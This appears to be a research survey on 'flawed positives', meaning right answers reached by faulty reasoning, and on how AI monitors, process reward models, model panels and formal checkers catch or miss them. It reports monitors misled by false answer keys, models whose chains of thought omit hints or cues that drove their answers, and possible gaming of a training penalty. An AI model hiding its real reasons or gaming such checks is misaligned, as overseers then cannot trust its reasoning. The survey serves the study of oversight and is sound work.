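They kept questions that had no images, required several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer instead of a list of options, which makes a lucky guess less likely. Three models each answered the remaining 79 questions, producing 237 solutions. Physicists annotated 174 of these. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 annotated all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its verdicts, and Claude replied. Claude later saw GPT-5.5's independent annotation and gave a final verdict. The lead author then combined the physicists' and models' labels and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. The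 final labels were 130 sound solutions with right answers, 83 solutions with wrong answers and 24 flawed positives.

The labelling rules counted any false statement as an error, even in a side remark, but allowed missing derivations and abandoned approaches as long as nothing stated was false. In one example given to the annotators, a solution uses a height of 2*R* in step 2 where the problem gives *R*, then makes a separate mistake in step 7 that determines the answer. The label is step 2 because the first error is there.

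Eight monitors, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then read the solutions under several conditions. In the blind condition, they saw only the problem and the steps. In another, they also saw the reference answer, described as unverified. In a third, they saw the same answer described as known to be correct, with a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

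Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 in the blind condition to 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the trusted one, but the improvement came from the easier cases, the solutions with wrong answers. The trusted answer raised average recall on those solutions by 0.299, and every monitor then caught at least 85% of them. On the 24 flawed positives, average recall went from about 0.52 to 0.44, a change of −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). Since the interval includes zero, the study doesn't establish that the answer made the monitors worse on these cases, but there is also no evidence that it helped.

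For example, suppose a program reads only the last line of each solution and flags the solution if that line differs from the reference answer. It would catch all 83 wrong answers, miss all 24 flawed positives and pass all 130 sound solutions. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.888, well above the monitors' average, without reading any of the reasoning.

Among solutions with right answers, giving the monitors the trusted answer raised their balanced accuracy only from 0.586 to 0.597. They became more likely to pass any solution that agreed with it, so they passed more of the flawed solutions as well as more of the sound ones. The trusted answer also narrowed the gap between weak and strong monitors. Without it, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528 and Fable 5 had 0.844. With it, they caught 96.2% and 98.8% of the solutions with wrong answers.

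Finding the error is harder than noticing that there is one. Exact localization rose only from 0.261 to 0.379. The share of faulty solutions in which monitors flagged a point after the true first error also rose, from 20.9% to 34.7%. This is consistent with monitors working backwards from the conclusion, but the experiment can't confirm that they did.

### Swapping the reference answer

The flawed positives may contain subtler errors than the wrong-answer solutions. To separate the effect of the answer from the difficulty of the error, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same and changed only the reference answer. They ran this test with seven of the monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because they could not turn off the randomness in its output.

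For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the monitors received the solution's own wrong answer, described as known to be correct, so each solution appeared to have reached the right answer. Flagging was 0.659 lower than with the true reference answer and 0.389 lower than in the blind condition, so a false answer was worse than none. In 177 cases, a monitor had named the exact first error when reading blind. Monitors passed 2 of these cases when given the true answer and 98 when given the false one.

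The researchers also tried the reverse, taking 50 sound solutions and supplying a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The flagging rate rose by 0.580. Of the 199 new flags, 165 were for a step in the middle of the derivation rather than the conclusion. If the labels are right, those steps were correct.

Stronger monitors were no better at resisting a false reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the wrong-answer solutions when given no reference answer and 26.8% when given a false one that matched the solution's answer. For Fable 5, the rate fell from 83.3% to 19.2%.

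Agreement with a reliable key is decent evidence of good reasoning, since 130 of the 154 solutions with right answers were sound. But the monitor's job includes finding the other 24. Keys can also be wrong, and Yeadon and colleagues judged that 16 of the original 99 were. A model that reproduces a wrong official answer creates the conditions of the swap experiment without anyone intending it.

The 24 flawed positives may be weak evidence. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. The people and models that labelled the solutions could also see the reference answer, so they may have missed some subtle errors for the same reason as the monitors. When both sides named a faulty step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time.

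More importantly, only 2 of the 24 errors were decisive. In the blind condition, the monitors caught these two 87.5% of the time on average, compared with 45 to 57% for the various kinds of incidental error. Yeadon and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusion from two solutions, but monitors may mostly miss the errors that matter least. This is less of a concern for the swap experiment because it used solutions that ended in wrong answers. That experiment shows how far a supplied answer can override a monitor's reading of the steps, but not how often this happens when the answer key is reliable.

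### Pupils' work and process reward models

The same weakness appears when AI tutors assess schoolwork. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) uses 20,964 pupil responses from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. To work out (−8) − (−5), a pupil might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer must be −3 because there are negatives. The answer is right, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3.

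Expert raters found 343 flawed positives among the responses, and 71% of them came from two types of question. T5, a small model trained on this kind of data, recognised 98.1% of the misconceptions behind wrong answers but only 57% of those behind right ones. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model used without further training, caught 83.6% of the 61 flawed positives in the test set.

In a more direct comparison, Gemini 3 Flash checked 400 faulty solutions to competition problems, written by models rather than pupils. It detected the error in 83% of those with a right answer and 93.5% of those with a wrong one. Errors were somewhat harder to detect when the answer was right, but a capable checker can evidently still find many that the answer doesn't reveal.

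False alarms are a bigger obstacle in the classroom. Flawed positives made up only 1.6% of the pupils' responses, so even a low rate of false alarms on the rest produces more false alarms than genuine finds, about 4.3 to one by Imran and Bulathwela's estimate. Giving Gemini more time to think slightly lowered its balanced accuracy. An easier option for a teacher who controls the questions is to choose numbers for which the common mistakes give wrong answers.

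A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, having learned from steps labelled by people or other models. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models on solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers and code execution, had judged how valid the steps were. The models' scores followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Lucky guesses scored about as well as sound solutions, and good reasoning that ended in a wrong answer scored nearly as badly as reasoning that was wrong throughout.

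The labels may be part of the reason. Human step labels are good but expensive, as *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes, so developers often generate labels automatically. One method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model continue the solution many times from a given step and rates the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. A bad step gets a good label if the model tends to recover from it, or to recall the answer regardless.

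That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two models that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested was trained on PRM800K, a large collection of *human* step labels. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points to a different problem with such data. Even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first decisive error, so correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones. A model trained on this mixture tends to score steps too highly, especially fluent, plausible ones.

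The scores have some use. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examines a sample of solutions by a small mathematics model. Claude judged that 26.28% of the right answers had flawed reasoning. The researchers ranked the right answers with the help of a process reward model and discarded the lower half, which removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. The filter still left about a third of the flawed solutions in place, and these figures imply that it discarded roughly 44% of the sound ones.

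### Flagging too much

A checker can also fail by flagging almost everything. In the physics study, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of the solutions. This gave it the highest recall of the eight monitors, 97.2%, but it passed only 7.8% of the sound solutions.

Ding and colleagues built a test, FlawedPositiveBench, that reveals both kinds of failure. Its solutions come from ProcessBench and all reach the right answer. The prompt includes that answer, but comparing it with a solution's conclusion doesn't help the checker, because the two always match.

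| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B | 87.5% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct found nearly every flawed positive, but about three in ten of the solutions it flagged were sound. It often flagged these for the kind of trivial fault mentioned in section one.

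The recall figures are far higher than those from the physics study. It is hard to say why, because the tests differ in many ways. The physics questions are much harder, and most of the 24 errors in the answers to them were side issues in otherwise good arguments. The mathematics test has more problems that the checkers can solve. A monitor's recall on one set of flawed positives is a poor guide to its recall on another.

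The last model in the table is one that Ding and colleagues trained themselves, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They noticed that a checker, too, can be right for the wrong reason. If it only has to decide whether a solution contains an error, it can guess correctly without finding one. This is the same problem that Wang, Wang and colleagues found in models that chose the better of two replies but gave flawed critiques. Ding and colleagues therefore rewarded the checker for more than its verdict. A correct verdict earned $+1$ and an incorrect one $-1$, and when the checker correctly reported a flawed positive, it also lost

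$$\frac{|\hat{t} - t^*|}{n},$$

where $\hat{t}$ is the step it named, $t^*$ is the labelled first error and $n$ is the number of steps. If the error is in step 4 of 10 and the checker names step 7, it loses 0.3. Qwen3-32B had supplied the training labels, and the trained model slightly outperformed it with an eighth of the parameters.

Clearer instructions may also reduce trivial objections. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for mathematics and engineering, includes a prompt that tells the checker to presume that a solution's process is correct unless it contains a fundamental error, such as a mistake in logic, calculation or fact. The checker records lesser imperfections separately. This separates untidy work from false work, but it doesn't quite separate decisive errors from incidental ones, because a factual mistake in a side remark can still count as fundamental.

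### Hiding the answer, or showing it later

If a supplied answer distorts the monitor's reading, withholding it helps only to a limited extent. A program can easily check the final answer against the key, so the monitor has to judge only the argument. But in the physics study, monitors that weren't shown the answer still missed nearly half of the solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. They also missed many errors in solutions with wrong answers.

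Yeadon and colleagues tried a compromise in which the monitor gave a blind verdict, then saw the trusted answer and could revise. This gave the best exact localization of any condition, 0.418. Average recall on the flawed positives was about 0.49, between the figures for blind monitors and for monitors that had the answer from the start. After seeing the answer, monitors flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed positives they had passed. They also withdrew some correct flags, so anyone looking for flawed positives should keep the first verdict as well as the revised one. The procedure requires a second call to the model.

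Outside tests and training, there is often no reference answer to hide, but the checker still sees the solution's own conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues hid that too by showing the solution one step at a time, as a system would have to do to stop a model before it acted. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.614 and exact localization to 0.196. Some of the loss comes from making a separate judgment at every step. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps will flag about 18% of sound ten-step solutions.

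### Marking schemes

Unlike a bare answer, a marking scheme lists the steps or ideas that a good solution to a particular problem should contain. For the rectangle, it might require the solver to add all four sides. A solution that multiplies two of them would then fail, even if it gave the right number. Imran and Bulathwela report that such schemes seemed to improve the detection of flawed positives in pupils' work in preliminary experiments.

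Somebody has to write a scheme for each problem, which is practical for an exam that thousands of people will take but not for a question a user has just typed. A scheme can also penalise a valid method its writer did not think of. Giving a checker a reference solution doesn't always make it strict, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one for each MATH-500 problem in section two and still flagged almost nothing.

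### Panels of models

Another approach is to ask several models. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had each model on a panel independently read the problem and the numbered solution, then list the defects it found. Each entry gave the step, an explanation, a severity rating and a quotation as evidence. One model objected to a claim that every root of a polynomial other than 1 must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. The claim fails in the simplest case, where the polynomial is (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2) and has −2 as a root. The rest of the argument depended on this claim.

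A moderator model then combined the lists. It either read the solution and merged the findings itself, or ran a debate between the panel members. For the debate, Wang, Singh and colleagues hid the problem and the solution from the moderator so that it would manage the discussion and not become an extra judge.

They tested the panels on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems with human labels on every step. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of recall and specificity over steps.

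| Checker | Score | Cost for 200 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 73.7 | $79.13 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, merged findings | 80.3 | $6.50 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, debate | 82.3 | $12.35 |

The best single copy of gpt-oss-120b, a cheap open model, scored about 69. Three copies together did much better, mainly because each caught errors that the others missed. The panel's members could all be the same model, but they had to be capable. Three copies of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B reached only 72.5. GPT-5.4, a strong model, scored 83.9 alone, and adding other models barely improved its score.

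Pooling every defect that any panel member reported, without debate, gave most of the improvement and beat debate for two of the six panels. Taking a majority vote on each step worked badly because members often noticed different errors or placed the same error at different steps. Debate produces a shorter, more orderly list, but it is slower. It took 2,173 model calls, compared with 200 for the single judge.

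Wang, Singh and colleagues then used a panel of four other open models to examine 1,920 solutions that Nemotron 3 Super had written to problems from the 2026 AIME. The panel reported an average of 4.86 defects per solution with a wrong answer, 2.31 of them "fatal", and 0.99 per solution with a right answer, 0.17 of them "fatal". It reported at least one defect worse than neutral in 372 of the 384 wrong-answer solutions and in 505 of the 1,536 right-answer ones.

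So the panel objected to about a third of the right answers, but no expert has checked its judgements. Some of the 505 will be flawed positives and others will be sound solutions that the panel flagged by mistake. We can't tell how many of each there are from the Hard2Verify score, because it covers faulty steps in general, not just those that led to a right answer.

### Equations and formal proofs

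An ordinary program can check some steps, such as 17 + 25 = 42, without any judgement. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) checks the explicit equations in a model's reasoning while the model is still writing, which takes little computation. This test would miss the flaw in the rectangle example, because the only equation there, 3 × 6 = 18, is true.

In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), only 32.9% of models' failures on word problems contained a false equation that a program could locate. In the rest, every equation was true, and the model had often misread the question or carried out the wrong plan correctly. One solution multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem did not call for, but made no arithmetic errors. The detector was less likely to flag a wrong plan of this kind (12%) than a correct solution (18.3%). The failures studied were wrong answers, but a right answer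 reached by flawed reasoning would pass in the same way if its equations were true.

Formal proof checking is much stricter. The solver, or a translator, writes the problem and the proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. It rejects any unjustified step, however plausible, including a jump from *x* = −827 to *x* = 73 or a division by *x* without showing that *x* is not zero. Once a proof is in this form, checking it usually takes little computation, and the verdict doesn't depend on whether the checker has the answer.

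Translating a solution into a formal proof can take far more work than writing an ordinary solution, because the formal proof must include details that a human reader would fill in. Somebody must also check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because the program will certify a valid proof even if it proves something else.

Translation can even remove the flaw. If the formal version of step 2 states that the perimeter of *any* rectangle is the product of its sides, no proof of it exists. If it states only that the perimeter of *this* rectangle is 3 × 6, the statement is true, and the program will accept a proof of it. A model may also find a new formal proof of an answer it first reached by luck, which establishes the answer but doesn't fix the original reasoning. A formal proof can detect a flawed positive only if it follows the written solution closely. Even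 then, it checks what the model wrote, which may not be how the model reached its answer.

Many decisions can't take this form. A proof assistant can verify the algebra in a physics solution once someone has stated the physical assumptions, but it can't verify that those assumptions describe a real violin, or that two photographs show the same skin lesion. Checkers in medicine, law or biology have to judge such claims from knowledge and evidence, but most work on step checking comes from mathematics, where errors are comparatively clear-cut. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides annotated errors for testing whether a checker trained on mathematical steps can also find mistakes in other fields, and treats that as an open question.

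## How can one find out what a decision was really based on?

Even a flawless written solution may have played no part in producing the answer. Reading it more closely won't show whether it did, because the text may look the same either way. The most useful tests follow the method Pfungst used with Clever Hans, changing one thing at a time to see whether the answer changes.

### Cutting the reasoning short

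To test whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning, an experimenter can cut off a finished chain of thought after some number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) and make the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer after an early cut as it did after the full chain, the later steps probably didn't decide it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn this test into a number, the *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR). Let $y$ be the model's answer and $T$ the number of tokens in its reasoning. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to $y$ after the question and the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after all of them. Then

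$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

A Bernoulli distribution describes an event that either happens or doesn't, in this case the model answering $y$. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two such events with probabilities $p$ and $r$, it is

$$H\!\left(\frac{p+r}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(r)}{2}, \quad \text{where } H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

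With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Take two models whose reasoning is only four tokens long:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average (CIR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, probability of its answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | |
| Model A, divergence from the end | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.457 |
| Model B, probability of its answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | |
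| Model B, divergence from the end | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0 | 0.039 |

Model A needed its reasoning to reach the answer, while Model B had nearly decided after one token.

Values as low as Model B's are common. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. Its CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of them, so training on outcomes does not reliably raise CIR. They also trained a copy to answer without reasoning. On the puzzles where CIR was lowest, this copy did about as well as the original or better, which supports the view that the model gained little from its written reasoning.

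For a single solution, the score is harder to interpret. A model that works out the answer in the first tenth of its text and spends the rest checking it will have a low CIR, because the average covers every token. A high CIR doesn't mean the reasoning is sound, because a model that actually simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes in its written reasoning can also score high.

### Could a reader get the answer from the text?

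Reasoning can matter to the model and still be too vague for anyone to check. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR). They delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, which leaves a text $t'$. Another model, the verifier, then answers twice, giving $a(q,t')$ when it sees the question $q$ together with $t'$, and $a(t')$ when it sees $t'$ alone. The measure is

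$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[a(q,t') = a(t')\big],$$

which is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they differ.

Suppose the question is what seven pens cost at £3 each. If the reasoning is "7 × £3", the verifier gets £21 with or without the question, so SR is 1. If the reasoning is "multiply the number of pens by the price", the verifier needs the question to work out the answer, so SR is 0.

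A low SR is good evidence that the reasoning is vague, but we can infer much less from a high one. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a text can score well with necessary steps missing. It can also score well with false steps. For example, a model computed the perimeter of the 3-by-6 rectangle by multiplying the sides. The verifier would get 18 from the reasoning alone. It would get the same answer if it also had the question, whichever rule it used, so this flawed positive has an SR of 1.

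### Early commitment and flawed reasoning

If a model has fixed its answer before it starts to reason, the reasoning need not be good. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such reasoning is worse. They cut each chain of thought at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they had the model answer several times and recorded the share of answers that matched its final one. They calculated a rank correlation, ρ, between these shares and the position of the cut. ρ is 1 if the share rises at every point and around 0 if there is no trend. They called a chain *prematurely confident* if ρ was below 0.4.

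Two models with 32 billion parameters answered questions from four benchmarks, and OpenAI's o3-mini acted as the monitor. It found more flaws in the prematurely confident chains on all four:

| Benchmark | Flaws per chain, premature | Flaws per chain, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
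| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Wrong answers don't fully explain the link between early commitment and flawed reasoning. Among right answers on CSQA, with the threshold for ρ at 0.5, the monitor found flaws in 12.5% of the prematurely confident chains and 3.7% of the others. Early commitment is therefore associated with flawed positives, but Gai and colleagues say that it "strongly predicts" flawed reasoning, and the differences outside CSQA look too small to support that. On GPQA, 91.5% of the prematurely confident chains had a flaw, compared with 81.9% of the others, so nobody could pick out the flawed solutions there by when the model committed to an answer.

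The measurements also have problems. Because ρ doesn't depend on the size of the rise, a chain that climbs steadily from 95% to 100% agreement counts as gradual. Gai and colleagues also tried a score that does depend on size, and it sorted more than 87% of the chains the same way. The monitor is a bigger worry. In their showcase example, a question asks which ideas a man called James might *not* like. The model writes that he would probably favour a "control model", then answers "manual". They treat this answer as contradicting the reasoning, but as quoted it is consistent, because something James would favour is the wrong answer to a question about what he dislikes.

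They also propose a remedy, called progressive confidence shaping. During reinforcement learning, they cut each solution at six points and measure how often the model gives the *correct* answer at each, which yields six shares $c_1, \dots, c_6$. They then compute

$$P = \eta\,(0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.1c_3 - 0.1c_4 - 0.3c_5 - 0.5c_6)$$

and subtract $P$ from the number that tells the training procedure how strongly to reinforce the solution. The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\eta = 1$, a solution whose shares are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 has a $P$ of −0.09, so it gains 0.09. One whose shares are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 gains 0.77. Both end in the right answer, but training favours the one that worked towards it.

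| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with shaping | Right answers with flaws, ordinary training | Right answers with flaws, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, easy arithmetic puzzles | 79.2% | 81.4% | 11.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, hard arithmetic puzzles | 19.1% | 61.1% | 23.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science questions | 68.5% | 72.6% | 58.3% | 43.4% |

Part of the large gain on the hard puzzles is unrelated to premature confidence, because the formula also rewards a failed solution if the model would have answered correctly when interrupted late in its reasoning. When Gai and colleagues applied the formula only to solutions that ended correctly, accuracy still rose, by 24 points instead of 42.

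A model could raise its score without reasoning any differently, by learning to answer badly when interrupted early. The drop in flagged flaws suggests that this isn't the main effect. But even after the remedy, the monitor still flagged more than two fifths of the small model's right answers on science questions.

### Planted hints

Truncation can show that an answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, but not what it depends on instead. In a *planted-hint* test, the experimenter adds a possible influence to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model picks B, she checks whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

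Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download). These write a long "thinking" text and then a separate answer for the user. The models were given 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint, and in 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong option the hint pointed to. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint.

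| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking and in the visible answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A person who read only the visible answers would find no trace of the hint in 67.2% of the cases. The share of cases with words referring to the hint only in the thinking differed widely between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 visible answers contained such words. Results also varied by type of hint. Models mentioned the professor in both the thinking and the visible answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint appealed to an earlier answer, 72.2% of the cases had the words only in the thinking.

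These figures are rough. The search terms included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of words of thinking for reasons unrelated to the hint. A model can also refer to the hint in words not on the list. Some of the models would have chosen some of those wrong options without the hint, so the hint did not cause all 10,506 answers.

The influence was easy to spot because all of these answers were wrong. If a hint points to the right option and the model chooses it, the model may have followed the hint or reached the answer without it, and one response isn't enough to tell which.

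### Unstated cues behind correct diagnoses

Many responses can, at least on average. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked for a diagnosis. They ran the same case a thousand times or more, then deleted one sentence, such as the one stating the patient's sex, and ran it again. Let $p_1$ be the share of correct diagnoses with the sentence and $p_0$ the share without it. The sentence must have influenced at least

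$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

of the correct diagnoses. If the model is right 80% of the time with the patient's sex and 60% without it, $R$ is 25%. The true share could be higher, because the patient's sex may also have contributed to diagnoses that the model would have got right anyway.

A judging model then read the chains of thought that led to correct diagnoses and noted which facts the reasoning used, not counting facts it only repeated from the patient's description. In a test with ten thyroid conditions, Qwen3-8B used the patient's sex in at least 19% of its correct diagnoses, on average over the cases where deleting it made a clear difference. For an entry in the records about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, the figure was at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason.

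Bürger and colleagues included in these figures only cases in which the model, made to answer without reasoning, gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time. This ruled out the possibility that the model had picked its diagnosis in advance and written the reasoning for show. Because the model needed its chain of thought, a truncation test could easily show that the reasoning mattered, yet the text left out a cue that had helped to decide the answer.

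Bürger and colleagues tested whether a cue, such as the patient's sex, influenced the model during its reasoning or only at the last moment. They took reasoning that the model had written without the cue and found the point where it settled on a diagnosis. They then added the cue to the patient's description, kept the reasoning before that point fixed and had the model answer. The answer shifted by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come earlier, while the model was reasoning, although the written reasoning showed almost no trace of it.

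The experiments took about 5,000 hours on powerful graphics processors, which limited them to fairly small models. They can show how often the cue must have influenced diagnoses, but not whether it influenced any particular one. An unstated cue also isn't necessarily a shortcut, since a patient's sex, for example, can be good evidence for a diagnosis. In that case, the fault is in the account of the reasoning, not in the decision.

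### Tracing a decision back to the pixels

For image classifiers, which write no reasoning, one of the best-known attribution methods is *layer-wise relevance propagation*. It starts with the score that a neural network gives to its decision, say 10 for "horse", and passes this score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

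$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is neuron $i$'s contribution to neuron $j$. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score.

Suppose a network has two input pixels and two neurons between them and the output. Neuron A contributed 8 of the output's 10 points and neuron B contributed 2. The first pixel supplied three quarters of A's input and half of B's, so its relevance is 8 × ¾ + 2 × ½ = 7. The second pixel gets the remaining 3. With thousands of pixels, these relevance values form a heatmap.

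Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used this method to find the watermark shortcut mentioned in section one. They compared two classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type called a Fisher vector model, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the test pictures, including those of horses. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. In some of the older model's heatmaps, most of the relevance was in the lower left corner, on a line of text naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a line, and apparently nobody had noticed.

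A heatmap alone is only a hint that the tag mattered, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's score for "horse" fell markedly, while the network's score barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye is impractical, so the researchers developed *spectral relevance analysis* to sort them. A program computes the heatmaps for all the pictures of interest, shrinks them to a common size and groups similar ones together. It also looks for clear gaps between groups, which suggest that the classifier uses distinct strategies. The heatmaps for the older model's horse pictures formed four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the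 other two, it lay on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

The sorting then showed that the deep network had learned a shortcut too. The researchers had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the network used the padding, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes, to recognise them. The researchers had missed this when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 types of object by hand. The program only sorts, so a person still has to look at each group and decide whether the strategy is legitimate.

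Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that a network can have several strategies for recognising what is in a single picture. They sampled many slightly different versions of one network and made a heatmap for each. For one picture of a pair of trousers, the heatmaps fell into seven groups. A single heatmap can therefore oversimplify how a trained network recognises something.

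### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary users would find a shortcut this way if they didn't know there was one. The researchers built the shortcuts themselves, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every training picture of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to that class. In normal models, the cue switched less than 10%.

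They then tried three kinds of explanation: heatmaps from four attribution methods, scores for how much a model relies on a concept the user names, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced a decision. When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at pictures that contained it, the heatmaps generally highlighted it. The heatmaps failed to reveal the blur even when the researchers knew about it and looked at blurred pictures.

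A user who doesn't know about the shortcut may look only at pictures that lack the cue. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty and normal models' heatmaps for such pictures, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. They concluded that the methods can't reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. For three of the four methods, the scores for models that relied on the tag were only 0.32 to 0.42, so the heatmaps did differ. But that helps only a user who has a normal model for comparison and can see why the difference matters.

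The heatmaps also often gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even when the model didn't use it. Someone who finds a suspicious bright patch therefore still needs to run a test like the one with the Ferrari.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were told that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue. These are the median ratings for the faulty models:

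| What people saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the model. Someone has to think of a concept before it can be scored.

This doesn't contradict the discovery of the copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues were experts looking through a whole collection in which many pictures contained the cue, and they sorted the heatmaps, a method that Adebayo and colleagues didn't test. The finding also explains why success stories are a poor guide to what an ordinary user would notice. Heatmaps may still miss cues such as blur, which have no distinct place in the picture to highlight.

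### Describing an internal state and showing what it does

Some newer tools describe a language model's internals in plain English. Šekrst and Geld examine one from Anthropic, the *natural language autoencoder*. One copy of the model turns an internal state, a long list of numbers, into a few English phrases. A second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from those phrases. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original. For recent Claude models, the reconstructions capture about 60 to 80% of the variation.

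A good reconstruction shows that the phrases identify the state, but not that they correctly describe what the state does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description claiming both that the state responds to apologetic vocabulary such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The second copy may need only the claim about vocabulary, in which case the reconstruction would be just as good even if the claim about bad news were false.

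In tests that partly support this, the developers deleted single claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Deleting a true claim did more harm than deleting a false one, so the score does depend partly on truth. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting one on an unrelated subject, which suggests that a false claim earns some credit if its subject is close. The tests covered only claims about the text the model had been reading, and not claims about what the model was doing with that text, which are the ones that would reveal a flawed positive.

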